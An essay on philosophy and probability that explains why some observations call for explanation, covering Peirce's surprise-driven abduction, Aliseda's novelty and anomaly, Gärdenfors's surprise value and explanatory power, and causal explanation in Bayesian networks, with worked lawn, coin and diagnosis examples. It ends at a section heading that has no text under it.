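# Why some observations need explaining and others do not

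## What it means for an observation to need explaining

People observe far more than they try to explain. Someone who knows that it has been raining and sees that the lawn is wet may ask why the grass is wet. The rain answers her question, and she will rarely ask why it rained. *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks* (Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff, 2012) uses this example to point out that when a computer program produces explanations, what it has observed may differ from what its user wants explained. Philosophers who study knowledge and psychologists who study curiosity have met the same problem in people.

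People seek explanations for only some of what they observe. The psychologists Liquin and Lombrozo (2020) listed facts that nobody asks about, such as the exact height of some 57-foot tree, the fact that dogs have eyes, and the odd number of chairs in a conference room. All of these presumably have explanations. But an observer who expects the tree's species to stop at 50 feet might ask why this one is taller, because it contradicts her belief. This suggests that a fact needs explaining when it is surprising, that is, when it conflicts with what a person already believes. The view goes back to the American philosopher Charles Peirce, and the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gave it a more exact form.

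### The basic terms

The explanandum (plural explananda) is the fact that an explanation has to account for, and the explanans is whatever someone offers to account for it. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) brought both words into common use, and it begins with the example of a mercury thermometer. The explanandum is that when the thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury column drops briefly before it rises. The explanans contains particular conditions and general laws. The conditions are that mercury partly fills a glass tube and that the tube is now in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand with heat, mercury considerably more, and that glass conducts heat poorly. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury drops. Then the mercury warms up, expands more than the glass, and rises past its original level.

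Hempel and Oppenheim applied "explanandum" to the sentence that describes the phenomenon. Most later writers apply it to the fact itself, but the difference matters little here. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the explanans be true and testable, that it contain at least one law, and that the explanandum follow from it logically. An explanation of the 57-foot tree's height could meet all of these conditions. They separate good explanations from bad ones but don't determine which facts need explaining, so they help little with the wet lawn.

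In the lawn example, the rain is a background observation, an observed fact that is not itself being explained but may form part of an explanation. Nielsen and colleagues defined the explanandum as a subset of the observations so that the remaining observations could be used to explain it.

Abduction is reasoning from a fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), the word has two senses. Peirce, who coined it, used it for the stage of inquiry where people come up with hypotheses. Most philosophers now use it for inference to the best explanation, which means justifying a hypothesis by showing that it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, two friends, Tim and Harry, have had a terrible row. Somebody then reports seeing them jogging together, and the listener concludes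 that they have made up.

The row in this story is also a background observation, but unlike the rain, which answers the question about the grass, it raises the question about the jogging. Without the row, two friends jogging together would not be puzzling. A background observation can therefore make a fact puzzling as well as intelligible.

### What "this needs explaining" can mean

The sentence "this needs explaining" can mean at least three things, and people who use it often do not say which they mean. It can mean that people do ask why, that they have good reason to ask why, or that the fact is unlikely to be due to chance, which is a problem for any theory that treats it as a coincidence.

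This division simplifies one by the philosopher Dan Baras, who listed five senses of "needing explanation" in *Introducing an idea*, the opening chapter of his book *Calling for Explanation*. Baras separated fitting curiosity from a practical reason to look for an explanation, whereas this division counts both as having good reason to ask. He also noted that people sometimes mean only that they currently lack an explanation. Fitting curiosity normally requires lacking an explanation, but that is a weak claim by itself, since most people can't explain the number of chairs in most rooms.

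An observation can need explaining in all these senses at once. Suppose a coin tossed many times alternates between heads and tails without a break. Observers will rightly be curious, it is worth their while to look for a cause, and they should conclude that something other than chance is at work, perhaps a mechanism that turns the coin over between tosses. Baras suspects that examples like this one are partly to blame for the confusion, because nobody has to choose between the senses when discussing them.

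In other cases, an observation makes someone look for a meaning behind it but gives them no good ground to reject coincidence, so we have to choose which of the two counts as needing explanation. Baras described a talk of his own at which the projector failed, the administrator was off sick, every relevant secretary was out, and security staff then cleared the building because of a suspicious object. He found it hard not to think that the universe was against him, though he also thought that conclusion irrational.

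A dispute in the philosophy of physics shows that we can have good reason to seek an explanation for something without having good reason to reject chance. Physicists explain the present state of the universe by supposing that its entropy (roughly, its disorder) was once much lower. But the same statistical theory that explains why entropy rises makes that early state extremely improbable. Huw Price argued that the early state calls for explanation, and Craig Callender argued that it does not. On Baras's reading, they were making different claims, so both could be right. Price meant that physicists lack an explanation and should try to find one, while Callender meant that a theory is not necessarily worse for leaving the early state unexplained.

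The same caution applies to the evidence about surprise. Experiments on curiosity measure whether people do ask why. *Explanatory Inquiry and the Need for Explanation* (Grimm 2008) starts from the same phenomenon, asking why some situations puzzle us and others do not. Peirce's pattern of reasoning, which runs from a surprising fact to a reason to suspect a hypothesis, and Gärdenfors's definition of a fact that requires explanation both concern good reason to ask. An experiment might show that people are most curious about whatever surprises them, but it would not follow that they ought to be, and still less that surprising facts are seldom coincidences. More ambitious arguments depend on that last claim, such as the argument that a universe with physical constants suited to life must have had a designer or be one of very many universes.

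### The thesis about surprise

*Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014), an artificial intelligence paper on programs that diagnose faults and diseases, briefly states the idea that surprise marks out the facts to explain. In a short survey of the field, Yuan and colleagues write, "Not every observation needs explanation." They recall that MYCIN, an early medical program, matched or beat specialists at diagnosis in tests, yet doctors remained reluctant to use such systems, in large part because the programs could not explain their advice clearly. To do better, a program has to settle what it is explaining before it looks for an explanation.

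They argue that surprise triggers the search for an explanation, that some observations do not need explaining and can instead be part of an explanation, and that it may be hard to decide which observations need explaining.

For the part about surprise, they cited a 1948 selection of Peirce's writings and Gärdenfors's book *Knowledge in Flux* (1988). They took from Peirce the claim that a surprising fact is "a common trigger" for abduction, which allows abduction to begin in other ways. They took from Gärdenfors the claim that what requires explanation is what produces "cognitive dissonance", his term for a clash between a fact a person has accepted and the rest of her beliefs. They joined the two claims with "in other words", but the second is much stronger. A single expected fact that still needs explaining would refute the second claim but not the first.

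Yuan and colleagues cited two papers for the claim that observations can serve as explanations. One was by Nielsen and colleagues, from whom they borrowed the wet grass example. The other, earlier paper was *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013), which first appeared in 1997 and only partly supports the claim. It treats the explanandum as one observation among several, but it also requires, following Gärdenfors, that an explanation not be something the listener already knows in full. Rain therefore cannot by itself explain the wet grass to a person who watched the rain fall. The explanation must also include something new to her, such as the causal link between the two. Nielsen and colleagues set no such condition and allow observed facts into an explanation as they stand.

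Yuan and colleagues are the only source for the remark that choosing the explanandum may be hard. They made it in one sentence before turning to what makes an explanation good.

### The lawn as a network of probabilities

Much of the work on surprise and explanation uses probabilities, and it is easier to follow with numbers added to the lawn example. Suppose the probability that it rained last night is 0.2 and the probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.1. Suppose also that the two are independent, so learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. All the numbers in this example are invented.

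The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that A holds on the supposition that B does. To find it, divide the probability that both hold by the probability of B. In the example, the probability of wet grass is 0.99 given both rain and sprinkler, 0.9 given either one alone, and 0.05 given neither, since dew or a spilled bucket might also wet the lawn. There are four cases:

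| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of the case | Probability of wet grass in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.0198 |
| yes | no | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.1620 |
| no | yes | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.0720 |
| no | no | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.0360 |

The products add up to 0.2898, the overall probability of wet grass.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of such a situation. Each variable is a point, arrows run between the points, and each variable comes with a list of probabilities that depend only on the variables whose arrows lead into it. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, illustrated the idea with a network in which the season influences both rain and sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The lawn needs only three variables, with one arrow from rain to wet grass and another from sprinkler to wet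 grass. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor for each variable:

P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

The saving is trivial with three variables. It is considerable in a medical network with hundreds of diseases, where nobody could list every combination.

Probabilities can be calculated along the arrows, from cause to effect, or against them, from effect to cause. Given rain, the probability of wet grass rises from 0.29 to 0.909. Given wet grass, the probability of rain rises from 0.2 to about 0.63, and the probability that the sprinkler was on rises from 0.1 to about 0.32. If the observer then learns that it rained, the probability for the sprinkler falls to about 0.11, close to the original 0.1. Writers on Bayesian networks call this explaining away, because the rain accounts for the wet grass well enough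 that the grass is hardly evidence for the sprinkler any more.

Rain and wet grass thus raise each other's probability by the same factor, a little over three, yet wet grass does not explain rain. Chajewska and Halpern argued that people are tempted to think it does because they confuse explaining a fact with explaining a belief. "The grass was wet this morning" is an excellent answer if someone is asked why she believes it rained last night, but an absurd one if she is asked why it rained, because wet grass does not cause rain. We can distinguish the two questions by using the arrows, provided that they stand for causes, but not by using the probabilities alone.

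The example also shows a tension between the parts of the thesis. For someone who knows that it rained, wet grass has a probability of 0.909 and is no surprise, so observing the rain both answers the question and removes the supposed reason for asking it. Without that knowledge, wet grass has a probability of 0.29 and rain only 0.2, so if people asked about the less probable fact, they would ask about the rain rather than the grass. In a wetter climate, where rain has a probability of 0.9, wet grass has a probability of 0.83 and becomes the less probable fact, but in both climates the rain explains the grass and not the reverse.

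## How a surprising fact starts the search for a hypothesis

Peirce's account of surprise begins with habits rather than probabilities. He considered a belief a habit, because believing something means being prepared to act in a certain way. As Burks explains in *Peirce's Theory of Abduction* (1946), Peirce held that genuine doubt arises only when something interrupts a habit. Nobody can produce such doubt at will. Nubiola writes in *Abduction or the logic of surprise* (2005) that Peirce dismissed Descartes's deliberate doubting as "paper-doubt" and held that real doubt comes from surprise.

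### From a broken habit to a tested hypothesis

Peirce described the sequence in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903). An inquirer already knows something and therefore has expectations. If a new phenomenon fulfils them, it strengthens her habits of thought but teaches her nothing. If it surprises her, it upsets those habits, and she wants a new idea that will connect the phenomenon with her earlier experience. Peirce wrote that this is what people mean when they say they want a surprising fact explained. The inquirer then frames a hypothesis by abduction.

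Mohammadian's *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy* retells a case from astronomy in which a surprising fact started the search for a hypothesis. In 1964 and 1965, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson pointed a radio antenna at dark parts of the sky, where they expected no source of energy, and picked up noise equivalent to about 4 degrees above absolute zero. The possible sources included New York City, pigeons nesting in the antenna, and a recent atomic test. They turned the antenna towards the city and found it too weak a source. They evicted the pigeons and washed away the droppings, with little effect. The noise did not fade as the energy from the atomic test decayed. Then they heard that Robert Dicke's team had predicted faint, uniform radiation left over from a hot Big Bang.

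Peirce gave the pattern of such reasoning in his 1903 Harvard lectures on pragmatism:

- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The pigeon explanation fits this schema as well as the Big Bang does. Penzias and Wilson had reason to suspect the pigeons, but they were wrong. Peirce allowed for such mistakes by making the schema's conclusion weak. In a 1901 manuscript that Nubiola quotes, he wrote that asserting the hypothesis even very doubtfully would go too far. The inquirer may only pose it as a question, and asking it seriously commits her to a test. Aliseda (1998), in *La abducción como cambio epistémico*, adds that such an explanation calms doubt without ending it, since the hypothesis has to pass its tests before it becomes a belief.

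To test a hypothesis, the inquirer first works out what else would be true if the hypothesis were true, which Peirce called deduction. She then checks those predictions by experiment, which he called induction. He advised starting with the prediction that seems least likely to come true, because a single experiment can refute a valuable hypothesis but cannot establish one.

### Which facts demand an explanation

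Peirce also asked when this process should start. In another 1901 manuscript, on drawing history from ancient documents, he remarked that few logicians had tried to say which facts need explaining. Most seemed to assume that any fact needs explaining as much as any other.

Paul Carus thought that irregularity above all demands explanation. Peirce replied that nobody is surprised when the trees in a forest form no pattern. Nor did he wonder why the days on which he received an even number of letters bore no relation to the nights on which he saw an even number of shooting stars. Irregularity is the normal condition of experience, but a break in an established regularity does call for explanation. If someone merely expected a pattern in the forest and found none, she has to explain why she expected a pattern rather than the lack of one.

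For Peirce, an explanation supplies a proposition that would have made a fact predictable, or at least likely, to anyone who knew the proposition beforehand, so there is nothing to explain about a fact that had to happen anyway. He also sees nothing to explain when a die shows an ace, because this happens once in six throws and he has no hope of finding out how this throw differed from the others. He also considers facts that nobody had reason to expect or to rule out. If a brilliant new star had appeared on the day of the Lisbon earthquake, there might have been some explanation, but nobody would have had a motive to look for it. The remaining facts, which an inquirer had reason to expect would not occur, are the ones that need explaining.

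Peirce added that the demand for explanation grows with the strength of that reason, an idea that later writers turned into measures of surprise. His example was the discovery of Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had predicted a planet. Peirce's father, Benjamin, argued that this was not the planet Le Verrier had predicted, so people asked why it was so near the predicted position. They imagined that the odds against such a coincidence were 41,254 to one, the ratio of the area of the whole sky to one square degree. The answer was that a planet would lie that near the predicted longitude by chance about once in two hundred times. The coincidence was still improbable, but Peirce said this answer largely satisfied people.

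He tested the rule on everyday questions too. People have seen how far a ball rolls on ice, so they ask why it is hard to walk on. Walking on sand is tiring, but hardly anyone asks why, because vehicles struggle on it too. Likewise, an object's whiteness needs no explanation until the observer learns that the object is a crow and that all known crows are black.

Two of Peirce's examples give the rule less support. He was puzzled that space has three dimensions because he would have guessed two and then four, whereas most philosophers had no expectation and did not ask. He thought this a remarkable confirmation, but he reported both the expectation and the puzzlement himself, long after learning that the number was three. In the other example, he saw a woman on a streetcar whose face, manner and dress formed a combination he judged very unusual. He decided that it needed explaining and guessed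 that she was a former nun. The only reason he gave for not expecting such a passenger was that the combination is rare. Any exact arrangement of trees in a forest is also rare, so if rarity were enough, the forest would need explaining after all.

### Contradicted beliefs and unforeseen facts

In a 1909 passage that Aliseda quotes, Peirce distinguished two kinds of surprise. Active surprise occurs when someone expects one thing and perceives something that conflicts with it. Passive surprise occurs when someone has no definite expectation but does not suspect anything unusual will happen, as when a person sees a total eclipse of the sun that they had not anticipated.

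Passive surprise is hard to reconcile with the case of the new star, in which the lack of a contrary expectation removed the motive to seek an explanation. The 1901 manuscript suggests a way to do so. Peirce wrote there that each science begins with a phenomenon that violates "a sort of negative subconscious expectation", and he mentioned the twitching legs of Luigi Galvani's dead frogs. Similarly, the eclipse might violate an unstated expectation that the sun will keep shining until evening. But anyone who allows unstated expectations must say which ones people have, or every unforeseen fact will violate one.

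The logician Atocha Aliseda gave the distinction a formal version, first in her doctoral thesis, *Seeking Explanations* (1997). Let K be everything a person believes, including everything that follows logically from it, and let C be the fact she observes. Aliseda called the two triggers of abduction novelty and anomaly:

- **Novelty:** K contains neither C nor its negation.
- **Anomaly:** K contains the negation of C.

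She matched these with two operations from Gärdenfors's theory of how beliefs change. Expansion adds a belief to K. Revision removes whatever conflicts with the new belief and then adds it.

Suppose someone believes that rain and sprinklers each wet the patio, but has no belief about whether it rained or the sprinklers were on. She then sees that the patio is wet. This is a novelty, since her beliefs allowed for a wet patio or a dry one. If she adds the hypothesis that it rained, the wetness follows, and she does not have to give up any of her beliefs.

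Now suppose she believes that rain wets the patio and that it is raining, but she sees that the patio is dry. This is a case of anomaly, because the new fact contradicts what her beliefs imply. To accept it, she must give up either the rule about rain or the belief that it is raining, and logic does not determine which. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how important they are to the person, so that she gives up the less important one. Removing a belief restores consistency but does not explain why the patio is dry. If she gives up the rule, her remaining beliefs imply neither a wet patio nor a dry one, which is a case of novelty again. She still needs to add a belief that would explain the dry patio, such as that an awning covers it.

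People can also put off revising a belief by adding one explanation after another. The philosopher Donald Davidson once walked into the house next door, believing it was his own. He was not surprised to find his neighbour's wife there, because she often visited, but he was slightly startled when she offered him a drink. The furniture seemed to have moved, but his own wife sometimes rearranged it. He realised he was in the wrong house only when he noticed that the room was a mirror image of his living room. Nubiola retells the story to show how people interpret what they see according to what they expect.

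The phrase "conflict with current belief" covers anomaly but not novelty. According to Yuan and colleagues, Gärdenfors held that only facts that clash with a person's beliefs require explanation. On that view, the wet patio requires none, yet Aliseda describes it as the most common example of abduction in artificial intelligence. Some definitions in that field even exclude anomaly, because they require the background theory to imply neither the fact nor its negation.

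Novelty, however, is far too broad to pick out the facts that need explaining. Hardly anyone's beliefs imply how many chairs are in a conference room, so almost any number a person counts will be novel in Aliseda's sense. Aliseda (2007), in *Abductive Reasoning*, more accurately calls novelty a precondition for one kind of abduction. A novel fact leaves room for an explanation, but there may be no reason to look for one. The unforeseen eclipse is out of the ordinary, unlike the number of chairs, but a test of what K implies cannot detect that difference. Including probabilities in the description of a person's beliefs may work better, because she may think a fact very improbable without believing that it is false.

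### Frankfurt's objection to the schema

Peirce claimed that abduction is the only kind of reasoning that introduces new ideas. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the schema cannot introduce the hypothesis A, because anyone who accepts the premise that A would make C a matter of course has already thought of A.

Douglas Anderson replied that A may occur to someone in the premise and the conclusion at the same moment. Mohammadian finds this reply insufficient, because the person might still have thought of A earlier, and considers Michael Hoffmann's version of the objection stronger. The schema does not describe how anyone arrives at A. For example, knowing that gravity would explain a falling apple does not tell us how Newton came to think of gravity.

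Frankfurt then tried reading abduction as a filter that picks out which of the hypotheses people have already thought of are worth testing. He rejected this too, because the filter would let too many through: infinitely many hypotheses would account for any given fact. Peirce knew of this problem. He wrote that if a man is found stabbed in New York, the chief of police could put his finger on any name in the directory and guess that it is the murderer's. The guess would account for the stabbing, but it would be worth almost nothing.

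The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* replies that Frankfurt's argument works if a hypothesis makes a fact a matter of course whenever the fact follows from it. But hardly any philosopher of science now thinks that a hypothesis explains a fact just because the fact follows from it. If "a matter of course" means "satisfactorily explained", perhaps only a handful of hypotheses meet that standard. The entry leaves it to Peirce scholars to decide whether Peirce meant the phrase that way.

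The 1901 manuscript on ancient documents counts against that reading, because in it Peirce takes an explanation to be whatever would have made the fact predictable. It also contains a better answer to Frankfurt. Peirce required that a hypothesis be "likely in itself" as well as make the facts likely, and a name picked at random from the directory is not likely in itself. Elsewhere he credited people with an instinct for guessing well, and he gave rules for choosing which guess to test first, partly by cost. Penzias and Wilson only had to turn the antenna to test whether the noise came from New York. Mohammadian argues that abduction includes both guessing by instinct and ranking the guesses by rules. If so, the schema is only part of Peirce's account. Frankfurt's objections concern where A comes from and how to choose it, and they do not affect the claim that C must be surprising.

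### Whether surprise is a premise or only a cause

The surprise in the schema might be part of the reason for suspecting hypothesis A, or it might only be what set someone thinking. The difference mattered to Peirce, who, according to Burks, held that a person reasons only when she accepts a conclusion because she sees that it follows, not when the premises merely cause her to accept it. She can't control whether she feels surprised, so the feeling can only be a cause of her suspicion, not a reason for it.

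For Peirce, however, a fact can be surprising without causing the feeling of surprise. He thought the woman on the streetcar called for explanation although he felt no surprise at seeing her. He called the emotion "merely the instinctive indication of the logical situation", which is that C is contrary to what the reasoner had grounds to expect. The reasoner can state and check this, so it can serve as a premise.

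Many later writers have dropped that premise or treated surprise as a cause of the reasoning instead. Aliseda notes that researchers in artificial intelligence usually write the schema as "C; A implies C; therefore, tentatively, A", which applies to any fact, surprising or not. She restores surprise by treating abduction as a process that surprise triggers rather than as an argument. Coltheart and Davies (2021), in *How unexpected observations lead to new beliefs*, propose a psychological model in which prediction errors trigger new beliefs, which they apply to both delusions and normal beliefs.

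Peirce thought that probability had almost nothing to do with whether an abduction is valid, but the lawn example shows what the premise that C is surprising could contribute. Observing C multiplies the probability of A by P(C | A) / P(C), which cannot exceed 1 / P(C) because P(C | A) is at most 1. In the drier climate, wet grass can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most about 3.5, and it raises the probability of rain to 0.63. In the wetter climate, the limit is about 1.2, and the probability of rain rises only from 0.9 to 0.98.

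A fact that was likely anyway therefore cannot make any hypothesis much more probable. If "reason to suspect A" means that C makes A considerably more probable than before, surprise is part of the reason. If it means only that A is probable enough to take seriously, surprise is unnecessary. The observer in the wetter climate has stronger grounds for thinking that it rained, even though she expected the grass to be wet.

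## Measuring the conflict between a fact and the rest of one's beliefs

A person who asks why the grass is wet already knows that it is wet. If probabilities describe her beliefs, she gives this fact a probability of 1, like every other fact she accepts. So no fact she accepts is improbable given her present beliefs, and no explanation can make it more probable. This is a problem for measuring surprise by improbability.

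Gärdenfors solved this problem by measuring the fact's probability in a different state of belief, in which the person no longer believes that the grass is wet but keeps as many of her other beliefs as possible. He called the change to this state contraction. In the contracted state, wet grass has a probability below 1, and the lower that probability is, the higher the fact's "surprise value". As Chajewska and Halpern present the theory, the surprise value measures the cognitive dissonance between the fact and the rest of her beliefs. (The psychologist Leon Festinger used the term differently, for the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs.) The more an explanation lowers the surprise value, the more "cognitive relief" it brings.

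### Gärdenfors's definition of an explanation

Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, had already argued that nobody can tell whether one set of sentences explains another without considering what the person asking knows. His 1988 definition makes this exact. Let P stand for the probabilities a person assigns now, and P⁻ for the ones she would assign after contraction. If she accepts a fact E, then X explains E to her when two conditions hold:

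- X makes E more probable in the contracted state: P⁻(E | X) > P⁻(E).
- She does not already know X: P(X) < 1.

In Gärdenfors's example, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who knows nothing about his job or about asbestos needs to be told both that he worked in asbestos manufacturing for many years and that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer. Neither fact explains the cancer to her without the other. A close friend who already knows about his job needs only the statistic, and a doctor who knows the statistic but has never met him needs only to be told about his job.

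X has to raise the probability of E, but it need not make E probable. Carl Hempel had required a statistical explanation to make what it explains highly probable. This rules out cases like paresis, a disease that only people with long-standing syphilis develop, and few of them. *Artificial explanations* (Páez, 2008) describes an example from Gärdenfors in which Nietzsche has paresis. If someone asks why Nietzsche, of all people, developed it, we can answer that he had syphilis, which carries a small risk of paresis. This answer makes his paresis more probable, though still improbable. If someone asks why Nietzsche, of all syphilitics, developed it, Gärdenfors held that there is no explanation, because no further factor would raise the probability. Páez thinks it more accurate to say that the person asking already knows the explanation.

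Faye (2019), in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, objects to the whole approach. If he finds his dahlias wilted one morning and then hears that there was a severe frost, he is no surer than before that they have wilted. This is true but doesn't count against Gärdenfors, who compared probabilities only after removing the belief that they have wilted. Faye could better object by asking why a comparison made in a state of belief he is not in should tell us what he gained by hearing about the frost. Faye himself thinks he gained a missing piece of information. Páez suspects that Gärdenfors defined justification rather than explanation, because information that would have given someone reason to expect a fact need not explain it.

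### The lawn in bits

Gärdenfors required only that the surprise value rise as the probability falls. A convenient scale is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, in bits. A fact with a probability of 1 scores 0 bits, a fact with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit.

Contraction is easy when a person's beliefs come from a Bayesian network and some observations. According to Chajewska and Halpern, she deletes the observation she wants explained, keeps the others, and recalculates. In the lawn example, the observer has seen only the wet grass, so deleting that observation restores the network's original probabilities. Wet grass then has a probability of 0.2898 and a surprise value of 1.79 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits for two heads in a row.

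Explanatory power is the probability of the explanandum given the explanation, divided by its probability without it, both in the contracted state. The possible explanations compare as follows:

| Explanation | Probability of wet grass | Surprise value | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.290 | 1.79 bits | 1 |
| rain | 0.909 | 0.14 bits | 3.14 |
| sprinkler | 0.918 | 0.12 bits | 3.17 |
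| rain and sprinkler | 0.990 | 0.01 bits | 3.42 |

Rain and the sprinkler each wet the grass nine times in ten when acting alone. The grass is slightly more likely to be wet when the sprinkler runs than when it rains, because the chance of rain when the sprinkler runs is 0.2, while the chance that the sprinkler is on when it rains is only 0.1.

Gärdenfors measured explanatory power by subtracting the two probabilities, while Chajewska and Halpern divided them. One explanation might raise the probability of a fact from 0.500001 to 0.51, and another might raise the probability of a different fact from 0.000001 to 0.01. The difference is the same, but hardly anyone would value the two explanations equally. The surprise value falls by about 0.03 bits in the first case and by more than 13 in the second. The ratio reflects this, since its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits by which the surprise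 value falls. For rain, log₂ 3.14 is 1.65, which is 1.79 minus 0.14. But Halpern and Pearl (2008) point out in *Causes and Explanations* that subtracting and dividing always rank rival explanations of the same fact in the same order, because all of them start from the same probability.

This scale does not mark the point at which a fact starts to need explaining. Every fact that is less than certain after contraction has some surprise value, so anyone who wants a yes or a no must choose a threshold. Chajewska and Halpern say only that they expect a fact's probability "not to be too high" when someone asks for an explanation of it.

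### Explanations that should not count

Chajewska and Halpern raised five objections to Gärdenfors's definition. One concerns the difficulty of contraction, and the other four concern the explanations the definition allows and how it ranks them.

Under this definition, a fact cannot explain itself, because the observer already knows it, but any fact can be explained by a statement that combines it with almost anything she does not know. Suppose somebody has tossed a coin in another room. The observer does not know whether "the grass is wet and the coin landed heads" is true, and given that statement, wet grass has a probability of 1. The statement therefore has an explanatory power of 3.45, which is the maximum for wet grass and higher than that of rain, the sprinkler or both together.

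Even without this trick, people can pad a good explanation with irrelevant details. "It rained and the coin landed heads" has exactly the same explanatory power as "it rained", because the coin does not affect the grass.

The definition also ignores how probable the explanation was to begin with. If a common disease and a rare one make a symptom equally likely, they have equal explanatory power, though most people would prefer the common disease as an explanation. Chajewska and Halpern allow an exception when a trusted expert announces that the patient has the rare disease, because the listener accepts this and the disease's rarity no longer matters. Rarity still matters when the explanation is a guess, as it usually is when a program produces it.

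Chajewska and Halpern's remaining objection is that the definition lets effects explain their causes. Suppose a doctor tells Bob that David has a certain disease, and Bob asks why David has it. The answer "because he has this symptom" raises the probability of the disease, but Bob would not accept it. Under the same definition, wet grass would explain rain. Gärdenfors knew about such cases. He called them non-causal explanations and added a condition to define causal explanation. Chajewska and Halpern reply that all explanations of facts are causal, and that his extra condition still counts wet grass combined with a fact about an unrelated coin as a causal explanation of rain.

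Lowering an observation's surprise value is not enough to explain it, as Páez's example of a tourist in the Sahara shows. The tourist believes that it never rains there and is surprised to see a storm approaching. If somebody had told her beforehand that the barometer was falling, and that a falling barometer always means a storm, she would have expected it. That would have removed nearly all of her surprise, but she still would not know why the storm came.

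### Adding causes to the definition

Chajewska and Halpern therefore required explanations to be causal. In their version, a listener may be uncertain about the causal structure of the world as well as about particular facts. For instance, she may not know whether smoking causes cancer or whether some gene produces both a taste for smoking and a susceptibility to cancer. An explanation consists of a piece of the causal structure and the values of some variables that come before the explanandum in that structure. It may omit either part if the listener knows it, but she must not already know the whole explanation.

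Wet grass does not come before itself in any causal structure, so "the grass is wet and the coin landed heads" no longer qualifies as an explanation. Neither does a symptom offered to explain a disease. The new requirement also explains why the statistic about asbestos satisfies Mr Johansson's friend, who takes it to mean that asbestos causes cancer. "70% of the time that the barometer falls, there is a storm" would not satisfy the tourist unless she thought that barometers influence the weather.

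This repair changes what counts as an explanation but not how explanatory power is measured. Halpern and Pearl later changed the measure too, counting only the cases in which the proposed explanation actually causes the explanandum. In their example, taken from Gärdenfors, Victoria has a tan and has been on holiday in the Canary Islands. Gärdenfors accepted the holiday as an explanation of the tan. But it may have been overcast there, and she may have got her tan at a salon. Halpern and Pearl leave those cases out, so the holiday gets less credit than it would from the probabilities alone. A falling barometer gets no credit for explaining rain because it never causes rain; as they remark, making the barometer rise would not stop the rain.

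Nielsen and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They used the logarithm of a ratio much like explanatory power, but calculated the probability of the explanandum assuming that someone brings the cause about rather than observes it. Forcing the barometer's needle down does not change the probability of a storm, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

### The bag of coins

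In most early work on explanation in Bayesian networks, programs looked for whatever was most probable given the evidence, and used neither surprise nor explanatory power. In Judea Pearl's 1988 version, an explanation was a complete description of the situation, with a value for every variable, and the best explanation was the one with the highest posterior probability, that is, the highest probability given the explanandum.

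Chajewska and Halpern compared the two approaches with a bag of 100 coins. Ninety-nine of the coins land heads nine times in ten, and one lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it once, and gets tails. The overall probability of tails is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108, so the surprise value is 3.21 bits. There are two candidate explanations:

| | A coin biased towards heads | The coin biased towards tails |
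|---|---|---|
| Probability before the toss | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Probability of tails with this coin | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Explanatory power | 0.93 | 8.33 |
| Probability after the toss | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The explanation that the person drew the one coin biased towards tails has the most explanatory power, but the explanation that she drew one of the ninety-nine biased towards heads has the highest posterior probability. Neither satisfied Chajewska and Halpern. The first accounts well for the tails but is probably false. The second is probably true, but it makes the tails slightly more surprising, at 3.32 bits instead of 3.21, so it does not explain the result at all by Gärdenfors's definition.

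Explanatory power is also the factor by which the evidence multiplies an explanation's prior probability, the one it had before the toss. For a coin biased towards heads, the explanatory power is 0.93 and the prior probability is 0.99, so the posterior probability is 0.92. The posterior is high because the prior was high, even though the explanatory power is below 1. A person who looks only at the posterior cannot tell whether the hypothesis lowers the surprise or was already likely before the toss.

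The program's ranking of complete descriptions does not depend on how surprising the explanandum is. Each description already includes the explanandum, so its posterior probability is its prior probability divided by P(E), the prior probability of the explanandum. Because P(E) is the same for every description, dividing by it does not change their order.

Halpern and Pearl give an example of what such a program may produce. A forest almost certainly contains oxygen, so oxygen is a highly probable "explanation" of a forest fire, though learning that it is present would hardly make anyone expect a fire. Nielsen and colleagues found a worse case in a medical example. Without a certain drug, 70% of men and 30% of women recover, and with it only 60% of men and 20% of women do. To explain why a patient had recovered, the method that picks the most probable explanation selected the combination of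 being a man and having taken the drug, which had a posterior probability of 0.5, even though the drug made recovery less likely.

Ranking complete descriptions also makes the answer depend on irrelevant details. In Pearl's own example, which Chajewska and Halpern retell, a patient with a symptom is healthy with probability 0.8 and has a fatal disease with probability 0.2. Now suppose that, if he is healthy, he will take one of eight equally likely holidays next year. Each combination of health and a particular holiday has a probability of only 0.1, so the most probable complete description is now the one with the fatal disease, even though the probability that he is healthy is still 0.8.

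Explanatory power, when used alone, has the opposite fault of favouring explanations with unnecessary causes. Rain and the sprinkler together have more explanatory power than either by itself, though they occur together on only 2% of nights. Yuan and colleagues describe an electric circuit with four gates, any of which may be defective, and ask why current is flowing. A defect in one particular gate, or in either of two particular pairs, would be enough to explain the current. But a method that maximises the probability of the evidence selects the explanation that all four gates are defective, because the current is then almost certain.

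### Ranking by two numbers at once

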